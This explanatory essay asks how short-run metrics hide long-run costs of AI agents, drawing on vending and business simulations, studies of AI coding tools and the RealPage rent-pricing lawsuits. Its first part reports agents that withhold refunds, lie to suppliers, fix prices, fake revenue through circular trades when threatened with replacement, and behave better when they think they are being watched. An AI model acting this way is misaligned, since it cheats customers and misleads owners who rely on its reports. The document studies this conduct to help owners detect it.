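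Unlike Opus 4.6, Opus 5 made no false promises of refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved them. Across six Arena runs, it paid customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and effort by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

### What an unpaid refund costs in the simulation

Opus 5 seems to have been right about the penalty. Backlund and Petersson list every step by which the original simulation calculates a day's sales. In simplified form,

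sales = base sales × price effect × calendar and weather effect × variety effect + random noise,

with sales limited to what is in the machine. An AI model sets the base sales, the normal price and the sensitivity to price once for each product, and the simulation stores these values. Nothing in the calculation records how the agent has treated anyone. On the day after the agent ignores Bonnie, demand for Snickers is the same as if it had paid her.

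The second version added refund demands, but Epoch AI's description mentions no effect of refunds on later sales. Although Andon Labs could have included a penalty without announcing it, the published evidence suggests that an agent that withholds a refund receives at most some further emails. The score therefore rewards withholding refunds, because the simulation doesn't model the damage to the business's reputation.

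The agent that withheld refunds probably had no delayed cost to overlook. A real owner would still want to know that it broke a promise when doing so was profitable, but the simulation can't show whether the same agent would have paid the refunds if unhappy customers stopped buying.

A rough calculation suggests how much a memory would matter. Suppose Bonnie buys two snacks a week, each with a margin of $1, and complains in the middle of the year. If she stops buying, the agent loses $52 by the end of the year. Withholding a $3.50 refund therefore loses money on average if it drives away more than about one in 15 customers who complain. An agent trying only to maximize its balance would usually do better to pay the refund.

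The same agent would change its policy near the end of the year. In the last week, Bonnie is worth only $2 to the score, so refusing her a refund raises the score even if she is certain never to return. But an owner who plans to keep the machine for a second year still loses her business. To correct this, the designers would have to make customers remember how they were treated and count the value of those who remain when the year ends. The original version similarly added the value of unsold products to the final score.

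*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer simulation of 20 vending machines. Its customers have no memory either. Demand depends on price, weather, holidays and how full the machine is, along with random shocks that can last several days but are unrelated to the agent's conduct. However, the simulation fines the agent 1,000 yuan for every expired item it sells, so the fines for 40 expired Snickers bars would equal its entire starting balance of 40,000 yuan. Selling expired food, which cost the agent nothing in Vending-Bench, now has a large, immediate cost that is easy to attribute. The designers could impose this fine because they had anticipated the problem of expired food.

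Shi and colleagues based their demand model on six months of records from 99 real machines, and it reproduced total sales in an eight-week test to within 0.7%. So a model without customer memory can match real sales closely, at least over a period too short for a slow loss of goodwill to have much effect.

### Which agent would an owner keep?

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a May 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It still joined in price-fixing, but less often than they had. Its balance was much lower than those of earlier Opus models, so an owner who watched only the balance would have kept Opus 4.7.

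Most of the faults that Andon Labs found in Opus 4.8 were ordinary incompetence, so we can't conclude that honesty caused the difference. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it refused to lower the price of a Coke after sales had stopped.

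Part of Opus 4.8's trouble came from running at its maximum level of reasoning, where it produced about five times as much text as it did one level lower. It therefore had to compress its records of earlier events more often to fit its limited working memory, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. At the lower level it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Some of Opus 4.7's advantage in negotiation may have come from lying to suppliers, so honesty might explain part of the gap between the models. To find out how much, Andon Labs would need to run one model twice, with and without a rule against lying, and compare the balances, because two different models differ in more than honesty.

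Results from other models also suggest that bad conduct and high balances don't always go together. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that returned to lying to suppliers and was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena runs. The model finished behind both of its rivals.

| Model | Conduct in Andon Labs' tests | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel | Record of $8,018 in February |
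| Opus 4.7 | Deception and attempts to control competitors | Best balance without rivals as of June |
| Opus 4.8 | Some price-fixing, no deception found | Well below Opus 4.7, behind GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| Fable 5 | Lied to suppliers, started price-fixing | Below Opus 4.7, last in its Arena test |
| Opus 5 | Invented rival offers, ignored refunds, broke 11 agreements | Record of $11,182, behind GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena |
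| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in refunds, broke two agreements | Won the Arena |

An owner who chose the top earner in each comparison would sometimes get a dishonest agent and sometimes the one that paid refunds. She can learn little about an agent's conduct from its balance because refunds are so small compared with everything else. If Opus 5 had paid as much in refunds as GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena, it would have ended each run with about $108 less, or about 1% of its record balance. But if two agents bargained and stocked their machines equally well, $108 could decide which one the owner kept.

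The agents also had many honest ways to earn more. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, more than five times Opus 5's record. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system harms what its objective omits only once it has stopped wasting resources. These agents withheld refunds long before that point, probably because ignoring a refund request is easier than finding a cheaper supplier.

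### A simulation in which trust reduces the work

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench for giving feedback too quickly, since an agent that sets a bad price there sees sales fall the next day. In YC-Bench, an agent runs a small simulated technology company for a year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays wages that rise with every completed job.

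Each client has a level of trust in the company, which grows when the agent finishes that client's work on time. Trust cuts the work required on that client's later contracts by up to half and gives access to better-paid ones. Finishing a job for one client slightly lowers the trust of all the others, so an agent that spreads its work across many clients builds little trust with any of them. Like goodwill in Nerlove and Arrow's model, trust is a stock that builds up or declines over time.

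The agent can look up its trust level with any client, but the simulation hides which clients are dishonest. About a third of the contracts come from clients who offer attractive pay and then, once the agent has accepted, increase the work so much that it can hardly meet the deadline. Missing a deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised payment and lowers its standing. The agent has to identify these clients by noticing that its failures keep coming from the same ones. It sees only its last 20 turns and must write down anything it needs for longer.

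He and colleagues tested 12 models, three times each. Three models ended with more than $1 million on average: Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4. These three concentrated on one or two clients early, and their lighter workloads let them finish more jobs, which built more trust. Most of the others never built much trust with any client, and seven ended with less money than they started with. Half the models accepted dishonest clients' contracts more often than they would have by chance.

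Opus 4.6, which kept Bonnie's $3.50 in the other simulation, earned the most in YC-Bench. It neglected customers when their goodwill earned it nothing and cultivated clients when trust increased its earnings. Its conduct may have followed the incentives, but the two simulations differ in too many ways to prove it. In YC-Bench, the agent earns trust by planning well and has no obvious way to cheat an honest client, so even the most trusted supplier there might lie whenever lying was possible and profitable.

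The direction of cause is also uncertain. Trust reduces work by design, so it helped the leaders. But a model that is better at matching employees to jobs will finish more jobs on time, and so will both build more trust and earn more money.

The weaker models' results were more worrying for owners. Most of these models didn't invest in their company's goodwill, even though it was measured by a number they could check at any time and it affected profits within months. A real owner can't assume that an agent will protect her reputation just because doing so would be profitable.

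### A hard target and a threat of replacement

In YC-Bench, an agent can earn money only by doing the work. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they can reach a target without doing the work. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasting companies and two shops, and trade with one another. When the researchers told the agents only to maximise profit over 90 days, the researchers saw no misconduct, and no roaster they evaluated messaged its rival.

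The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, that only revenue counted, and that it could decide for itself how to reach the target.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, quickly proposed what accountants call a circular trade. The two firms would sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm would record $30,000 of revenue, enough to beat the target by half, and no money would change hands before the test ended because payment would be due in 90 days.

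Whether the trade happened depended on which model ran the rival firm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target and threat, and it refused in all three runs because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Another copy of GPT-6 Astra took part in all three runs, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two.

A profit target didn't prevent the scheme. Under the accounting rules, a firm records profit when it delivers goods, and goods it has bought stay on its books at the purchase price until it uses or sells them. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and had coffee listed on its books at $12,000.

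One of the firms then declined orders from both shops, which were real customers, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first and counted its price as a cost. The owner would have seen a record profit in the same month that her agent refused to supply her customers.

Sugiura and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to revalue stock at market prices at the end of the test. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra then made an inflated circular trade in only one run of three, and no other pair did. The two copies instead used a smaller trick, selling one grade of coffee to each other rather than to the shops, at the highest price the revaluation allowed. The second remedy was a sentence in the instructions that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud. It stopped the inflated trades, and the agents turned to legitimate methods such as selling below cost.

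An agent can raise revenue by selling below cost, which is honest but loses the owner money. Warning the agent against fraud rules out one way of raising revenue at the owner's expense, but the revenue target still rewards other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise weakening the reward for revenue.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the instructions mattered most, because the agents received a hard target, a threat of replacement and a statement that profit and financial health were irrelevant all together. Few real owners would write that last part, though an owner who rewards only revenue may convey much the same thing. The researchers also ran each pairing only three times, so the difference between three trades and two means little, but the contrast between GPT-6 Astra's three trades with itself and Sonnet 5.5's three refusals is clear.

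Circular trades are also easier to catch than withheld refunds. Anyone who read the accounts would notice coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, but an unpaid $3.50 refund leaves no entry.

### When cashing in a reputation pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) sets out when a good reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. In its model, an agent earns a reputation by serving customers well. The reputation has a level, such as an average rating, and a maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind it. A five-star average from 2,000 customers attracts more business than the same average from three customers.

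At any moment the agent can continue honestly or cheat once, take part of the money customers have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and start again from a worse position. In simplified form, cheating pays when

E > (V − V₀) + K + S.

E is what the agent can take at once. V is the value of its future income with its present reputation, and V₀ is that value after starting again. K is the direct cost of starting again, and S is any deposit the agent forfeits if caught.

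Suppose an agent earns $500 a month and could gain $3,000 by cheating. If it cheats, its income drops to zero and climbs back steadily as it rebuilds its reputation. Rebuilding for 18 months would cost $4,500 in lost income, so the agent stays honest. If it could open a new account for $100 and recover in six months, cheating would cost only $1,600, and it would take the money. Forfeiting a $2,000 deposit as well would raise the cost to $3,600, so the agent would stay honest.

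A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. It brings in more business, so the agent has more future income to lose, but customers also entrust more money to it, so it can take more at once. Deposits make honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues show that they can also affect how much effort an honest agent puts into quality.

Gatta and colleagues consider agents that trade under their own names on blockchain networks, where nobody may know who controls them and a new identity can cost little. Cheap identities would also let one person run several agents that rate one another highly.

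The model helps explain the behavior in Vending-Bench. Bonnie's complaint has no effect on later demand, so V and V₀ are equal, and even a $3.50 gain is enough to favor withholding her refund. On the last day of any simulation, the agent has no future income to lose, so only the penalties can deter it. In YC-Bench, the gap between V and V₀ is large, and the stronger AI models built trust.

An agent that works for a company is in a different position, because customers judge the company by what the agent does. If a shop's agent cheats them, the shop loses their future business. The agent loses something only if its objective includes that income or if the owner replaces it for what it did. An owner who judges her agent on quarterly savings counts only the first three months of V. If she later replaces it with a new version, the new agent starts with a clean record, but the customers are still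 angry with the shop.

Replacement can restrain an agent only if the owner finds out what it has done. When Opus 4.8 turned down dishonest options in Andon Labs' tests, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas earlier models had more often cited ethics. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm the act did. The evidence for this is thin, but if it is right, such agents would avoid misconduct that an owner is likely to notice and commit the kind whose effects reach her late and in small amounts.

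### From simulated customers to real ones

These agents often knew that their customers weren't real. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time". Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent might cheat simulated customers but not real ones, just as people can bluff at poker without cheating their customers at work.

According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has established this for AI models. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishments the designers had programmed. Days before the Arena results came out, Anthropic published its own tests, in which Opus 5 was less deceptive than the company's other recent models. Both findings can be accurate, because an agent may behave differently in different situations. An owner learns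 little from either test unless it resembles the job she has in mind.

A simulation can show that an agent is capable of something and record exactly how it happened. Nobody told Opus 4.6 to withhold refunds, and Andon Labs could trace the decision to a particular email. Klarna's critics could not trace even one lost customer this way. But how often the same thing happens in real businesses can't be learned from a simulation. Andon Labs also based its conclusions on a handful of runs, and its instruction to do whatever it takes is more extreme than most owners would choose.

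A simulation also can't measure how much goodwill a refused refund destroys, because its designers decide how customers react. Vending-Bench apparently includes no such effect, while YC-Bench is programmed so that trust halves the work. Google needed months of experiments on real users to estimate what a poor ad cost it. An owner who wanted to use a simulation to choose an agent would first have to know how her customers react to bad treatment, which she usually doesn't.

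She could still learn something by running the same agent through the same simulated year five times, varying how often unhappy customers leave, from never to always. If the agent withheld refunds in all five runs, she would know that it doesn't notice the loss of customers or doesn't respond to it, however often real customers leave.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of the real machines the company also runs, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Agents choose the stock and set the prices, and customers can send them requests. Real customers can also stop buying, a cost that the simulation leaves out. With only seven machines, Andon Labs could check almost every customer conversation by hand. An owner with thousands would have to rely on summaries, and an agent that counted Bonnie's complaint as resolved when it promised the refund would look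 fine in them.

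## AI coding tools: faster output now, harder maintenance later

The designers of those simulations had to decide how customers would react to bad treatment. Software projects offer records of real work that are nearly as detailed as a simulation's, because most projects keep every version of their code, with the date and author of each change. Researchers can use these records to see what happened to a project in the months after its developers started using AI. Here the owner is whoever runs the project, and the agent is a tool that writes and edits code. The short-run metrics are counts of output, such as lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main version).

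None of these counts measures how hard the code will be to change later. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts in software design that save time now but make later changes slower or even impossible.

### How good changes add up to bad code

Suppose a developer adds discounts to an online shop. She can copy the existing price calculation into a new page and alter the copy, which takes eight hours, or reorganise the code so that both pages share one calculation, which takes ten. Customers can't tell the difference, but if she copies the calculation, anyone who later changes how prices work will have to find and alter both versions.

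If every change takes a shortcut like this, and each shortcut adds three minutes to every later change, then change number n takes

8 + 0.05 × (n − 1) hours.

The 41st change takes 10 hours, the same as in tidy code. By then the shortcuts have saved 41 hours in total. The 81st change takes 12 hours and brings the total saving down to zero. Every change after that adds to a net loss.

A reviewer who looks at any one of these changes sees a working feature that was finished two hours early. But the shortcut behind it adds three minutes to each later change, and whoever makes that change will probably think the task was just harder than expected. Technical debt is a stock, like goodwill, but it does harm by building up rather than running down. An owner can reduce it by having someone reorganise the code, which is easier than winning back lost customers. A shortcut loses more time than it saves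 only if more than 40 changes follow it, so shortcuts make sense in a prototype that the owner will soon throw away.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people write with AI in open-source projects close without an explicit review. About two-thirds of the AI-assisted pull requests come from contributors who don't own the code they are changing, and projects approve these faster than those from core members. These contributors may never have to work on that code again.

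### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, measured what happened to open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an agent that can read a whole project, edit many files and run tests. They searched GitHub, a website that hosts code, for Cursor's settings files and treated the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), half of which had three contributors or fewer.

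The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that didn't. A before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would include growth that would have happened anyway, and comparing them with other projects only after adoption would mislead because adopters were busier to begin with. Suppose warnings about faulty code rise from 1,000 to 1,560 in projects that adopt Cursor, and from 800 to 960 in similar projects that don't. Warnings grew by 20% in the second group, so the adopters would have reached 1,200 at that rate. Their actual total is 30% higher, and that 30% is the estimated effect of Cursor.

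This comparison works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Cursor, which nobody can observe. To make that assumption more plausible, He and colleagues chose 1,380 comparison projects with similar recent activity and the same main programming language, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The method would still mislead if teams tended to adopt Cursor just as they began a large new feature, because their code would have become more complicated anyway.

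The researchers measured quality with static analysis, in which a program flags likely faults in code without running it, though some are false alarms. They also measured cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Three decisions in a row add three points, while three nested inside one another add six, because the reader has to keep the outer ones in mind.

| Outcome | Average effect of adopting Cursor | Change over time |
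|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +55% in the first month, then faded |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Three to five times as many in the first month, then faded |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Lasted |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Lasted |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | No clear change |

An owner who judged Cursor after one month would have seen output multiply. On average, that gain had disappeared after two months, but the added warnings and code complexity remained.

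Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. In a separate model that held project size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. So a team that wrote as much code by hand might have ended up with nearly as many warnings, and the owner has to deal with them either way.

The quality results also depend on the statistical method. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis with another well-known version of difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters. With this method, the estimates showed warnings falling by 10% and complexity by 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the groups were too small for this method to detect real effects. But its margins of error allow for increases of only about 14% in warnings and 20% in complexity,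 so small groups can't explain all of the difference between the two methods' results. The researchers advise caution about the quality findings, but the short-lived jump in output appeared with every method.

### Whether complexity slowed the projects down

If technical debt works as the example suggests, projects with more complex code should later produce less. He and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts the lines a project adds next month from its complexity this month, using earlier data to separate cause from effect. In their estimate, multiplying complexity by k multiplies the next month's output by k^(−0.718). Doubling it would therefore cut output by about 39%. (The paper's text gives a larger drop, 64.5%, which doesn't match this coefficient.)

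The 41.6% increase that the researchers attribute to Cursor would cut output by about 22%. But in the same model, Cursor itself raises output to 2.8 times its former level, so the slowdown would cancel only a small part of the gain. The researchers agree that debt alone probably can't explain why the gain vanished within two months.

They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation, although people may also edit settings more in months when they are busy. Either way, the fading output is weak evidence that technical debt had slowed these projects.

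### Giving the code to someone else

A more direct test is to have new developers extend code written with and without AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 developers, nearly all professionals. First, 76 of them added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, about half using AI assistants. Each of the other 75 then extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

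Those who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. The quality of the finished code was almost the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a ten-point scale.

Developers who inherited code written with AI more often made an already complicated section worse (55% against 31%), but they also more often removed such a section (20% against 9%). In the first phase, the two people who wrote the most code with AI also got the highest quality scores, so heavy use of AI doesn't have to produce bad code. The quality scale comes from CodeScene, which sells tools for measuring code quality and employs the lead author.

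This is good evidence against a large, immediate penalty, but weaker evidence against a small one that accumulates. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost, so the experiment could not have detected the extra three minutes per change that wiped out all the savings after 81 changes in the online shop example. Each solution also changed hands only once. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution. Many of them may never have started, but anyone who gave up because the code was bad is missing from the results. The assistants dated from late 2024 and mostly completed code or answered questions, so few participants left whole tasks to an agent.

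### A company that doubled its pull requests

Newer evidence comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Three members of the research team also wrote the Cursor study.

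The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their early 2025 level. Some of this increase would have happened without AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been. The gain faded in the Cursor projects, but here it grew with time, from about 1.5-fold three months after a developer started using AI to twofold after nine.

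The researchers also checked whether people were just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that they weren't, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
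| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The company now had three times as many pull requests but only one and a half times as many reviewers. It kept up mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. People still approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, even though less reviewing should let more faulty code through. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out a gradual one.

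### What a steady revert rate can show

Reverts are a good indicator of failures that people notice quickly, such as when a merged change breaks the product and a colleague undoes it the same day. If AI had made such failures much more common, the company's records would probably show it.

Technical debt doesn't cause that kind of failure. Nobody reverts the copied price calculation, because it works. Even if someone notices months later that copying it was a bad idea, undoing it would break the newer code that depends on it. So the revert rate can stay steady while each change takes longer than the last.

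Counting reverts can also miss ordinary bugs, because a developer whose agent can write a repair in minutes may prefer to fix a faulty change rather than undo it. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, so fixes made up a larger share of the work. This is weak evidence that developers were repairing faulty changes, since the fixes may have been for old bugs that people finally had time for. The researchers couldn't tell which, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

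Reverts fell as a share of pull requests, but the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold. If each revert means that something broke for customers, they had more trouble than before, even though the average change was no riskier.

Most of the AI-written code was also still new. The share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. If shortcuts take years to make maintenance harder, it is too early to see the effect. The owner would learn more by tracking how long similar changes take in the same part of the code. He and colleagues do report that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The delay seems to come from crowded review queues and longer discussions rather than rework, because these changes went through no more rounds of revision than others.

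### More code, but few extra releases

Even without technical debt, more code may bring an owner little benefit. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits by 180%. It raised the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and the number of finished versions they released by only 30%.

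Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do. Suppose a release takes 10 hours of writing code and 10 hours of reviewing, testing and deciding what to publish. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the release still takes 11 hours instead of 20. Even if writing took no time, output could only double. They estimate that people and AI substitute for each other poorly, so even a lot of extra code can't make up for a shortage of human attention.

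This explanation doesn't require the code to be bad. The researchers measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads in four app marketplaces. They found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no growth in people's total use of them, and more of the apps attracted hardly any users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

Still, both explanations can contribute. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases, or roughly 13 times as much new code per release. Some of that code is surely trivial and some never reaches a release, but somebody has to maintain the rest. An owner who judged the tools by commits would overestimate the gain in releases sixfold and count the additional code as an achievement.

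### Will better agents clean up the mess?

One counterargument is that technical debt will stop mattering because agents will do the maintenance too. Complexity scores measure how hard code is for people to follow, but an agent may read nested decisions easily. Future agents may also be able to reorganise old code with little effort. If so, it makes sense to take shortcuts now and let a better agent fix them later, just as it makes sense to borrow money if repaying it will become easier.

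For the online shop, if agents cut the time each shortcut adds to later changes from three minutes to 18 seconds, the savings would last for 801 changes instead of 81. That is long enough for many projects, though not for one that merges hundreds of changes a month. An agent that reorganised the code as it went could keep the savings forever.

In early 2026, coding agents still usually made their own code worse as they extended it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested 15 agents on 36 problems that required each agent to repeatedly extend its own earlier code. Complexity became more concentrated in a few places in 77% of runs, and redundant lines built up in about as many. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent solved a whole problem. Code from 473 human-run projects deteriorated less often and less severely. Instructions to write good code made the agents' first versions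 up to a third cleaner, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate.

Agents released since then may do better, and the benchmark doesn't show how much of the failure came from messy code rather than from the difficulty of the tasks. The company's records hint at a similar problem with older code. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. If agents struggle with old code because of what has accumulated in it, they may later struggle with today's new code too. But the older code also used older technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of that technology from the effect of the code's age.

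Even if agents can work on code that no person understands, such code makes the owner dependent on them. She can't go back to human developers without first paying someone to untangle it, so she has to accept whatever the agents cost. At the company, monthly spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Developers were using the agent far more, and nothing suggests that messy code caused the increase, but an owner who tracks only pull requests wouldn't notice if messy code were raising her costs.

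A fairly simple experiment could test whether agents will keep up with worsening code. Researchers could save a copy of a codebase every three months for two years, then ask one agent to make the same 20 changes to each copy. With the same agent throughout, any rise in time, cost or failures must come from the code. Repeating the test with a newer agent would show whether agents are improving faster than the code is getting worse. Later copies would also be larger, which makes changes harder even in tidy code, so the researchers would need to randomly assign some teams to clean up their code regularly, for comparison. If a new agent worked as cheaply on the neglected code as on the tidy code, the owner could safely ignore the debt. If its work on the neglected code cost more each quarter, she would know roughly how much each shortcut was costing her.

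## Rent-setting software: legal exposure built up one price at a time

An owner can have someone review her code for technical debt, but legal exposure can be harder to check because it may depend on what her competitors are doing. For example, many American landlords used software from RealPage, a Texas company, to set their rents. Tenants and the federal government later sued, claiming that the software had helped competing landlords raise rents together.

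RealPage sells pricing software, not an autonomous agent. The software recommended rents that a property manager could reject, although many landlords let it change rents automatically within set limits. The landlord, which may own apartment buildings or manage them for others, is in the position of an agent's owner. Using the software created legal exposure for the landlord and put its credibility with regulators at risk.

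### How the software chose a rent

The most detailed public account is the government's complaint of January 2025, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes internal documents and sworn testimony, but the government chose the quotations, and the main parties have settled without a trial.

According to the complaint, landlords using RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, sent the company private data every night. The data included what each tenant paid after discounts, the length of each lease and the number of applicants. A competitor could find advertised rents online, but not the terms of renewals. RealPage also took data from its other products, which gave it records on more than 16 million apartments, about five times as many as YieldStar and AI Revenue Management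 priced.

AI Revenue Management used these records in three steps. A few times a year, RealPage trained a model on millions of past leases to predict supply and demand, and applied the same model to every client. Each night, the software compared a building's new leases with its forecast, checked rents in similar buildings nearby and recommended a rent for each floor plan. It calculated how far to move the rent by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price. After the manager chose a rent, the software adjusted it for each apartment to account for such things as the view and how long the apartment had been empty.

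That last step also raised the price of any lease that would end when many others did. With a popular setting turned on, the software factored in how many competitors' leases would end then too. So even a manager who rejected every recommendation would charge rents influenced by competitors' private data.

Other rules kept rents from falling. The software never recommended a rent below the range it had calculated for competing buildings. If it predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, it lowered the target and calculated the rent that would earn the most from fewer tenants.

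Landlords who used RealPage's pricing advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. A landlord who lets 96 of her 100 apartments at $1,500 a month collects $144,000. If she raises the rent to $1,600 and lets only 92, she collects $147,200, which is 2.2% more, although four more apartments are empty.

RealPage advertised that its clients would outperform the market by 2% to 7% a year. The landlords in a market can't all outperform it, but they can all collect more rent. RealPage often told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships".

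### Why no single price looked illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, but not high rents themselves. A landlord may raise the rent because her building is full or because her neighbours have raised theirs, as long as she decides independently.

Suppose two buildings face each other and the rent in both is $1,500. Building A fills up, and the software recommends $1,530. Because rents near Building B have now risen, it recommends $1,530 there too, even though B has no more applicants than before. A month later B fills up, its rent goes to $1,560, and A's rises to match. Each increase is about 2% and has an ordinary business reason.

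An auditor with only one building's records would see a landlord keeping up with the market. She would need both buildings' records to discover that the same system was moving both rents. Neither landlord had the other's records, but RealPage had both sets. In 2020, one of its executives noticed that trends at competing buildings using YieldStar had become "eerily similar".

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) attributes the harm to the widespread use of a common pricing model that relies on competitors' private data. A landlord who changes nothing therefore becomes part of a more harmful arrangement as more nearby landlords adopt the software. According to the complaint, five or fewer landlords managed more than half of the apartments in 595 zip codes with at least 1,000 apartments each, so a few companies could cover much of a neighbourhood.

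Some people had recognised the legal risk. A potential client told RealPage that using other subscribers' private data was "classic price fixing". In a third RealPage product, landlords entered competitors' rents by hand. In 2018 training slides for that product, RealPage told clients it couldn't enter those rents for them because doing so might count as illegal collusion. The complaint argues that YieldStar and AI Revenue Management do what RealPage warned against in those slides.

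The complaint doesn't establish whether such warnings reached the people who decided to keep the software. If they did, the landlords may have thought the revenue was worth the risk.

### Four years of lawsuits

Landlords had been using YieldStar for years before the public heard much about it, and the complaint's figures on how often they accepted its recommendations go back to January 2017. In October 2022, ProPublica published an investigation into RealPage's use of private data. Late that year, RealPage began warning landlords at its user meetings not to discuss prices, discounts or strategy, topics the complaint says RealPage had encouraged them to discuss.

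Tenants soon sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024. In January 2025 the government added six landlords to its case, including Greystar, the largest in the country.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to price apartments, with narrow exceptions. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old and can't come from current leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage paid no financial penalty under this settlement, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*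 (2025).

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) called parts of the agreement ambiguous and urged the government to keep watching rents as well as RealPage's conduct. RealPage could follow every rule about data and rents could still stay above the competitive level.

A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina continued its own case (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

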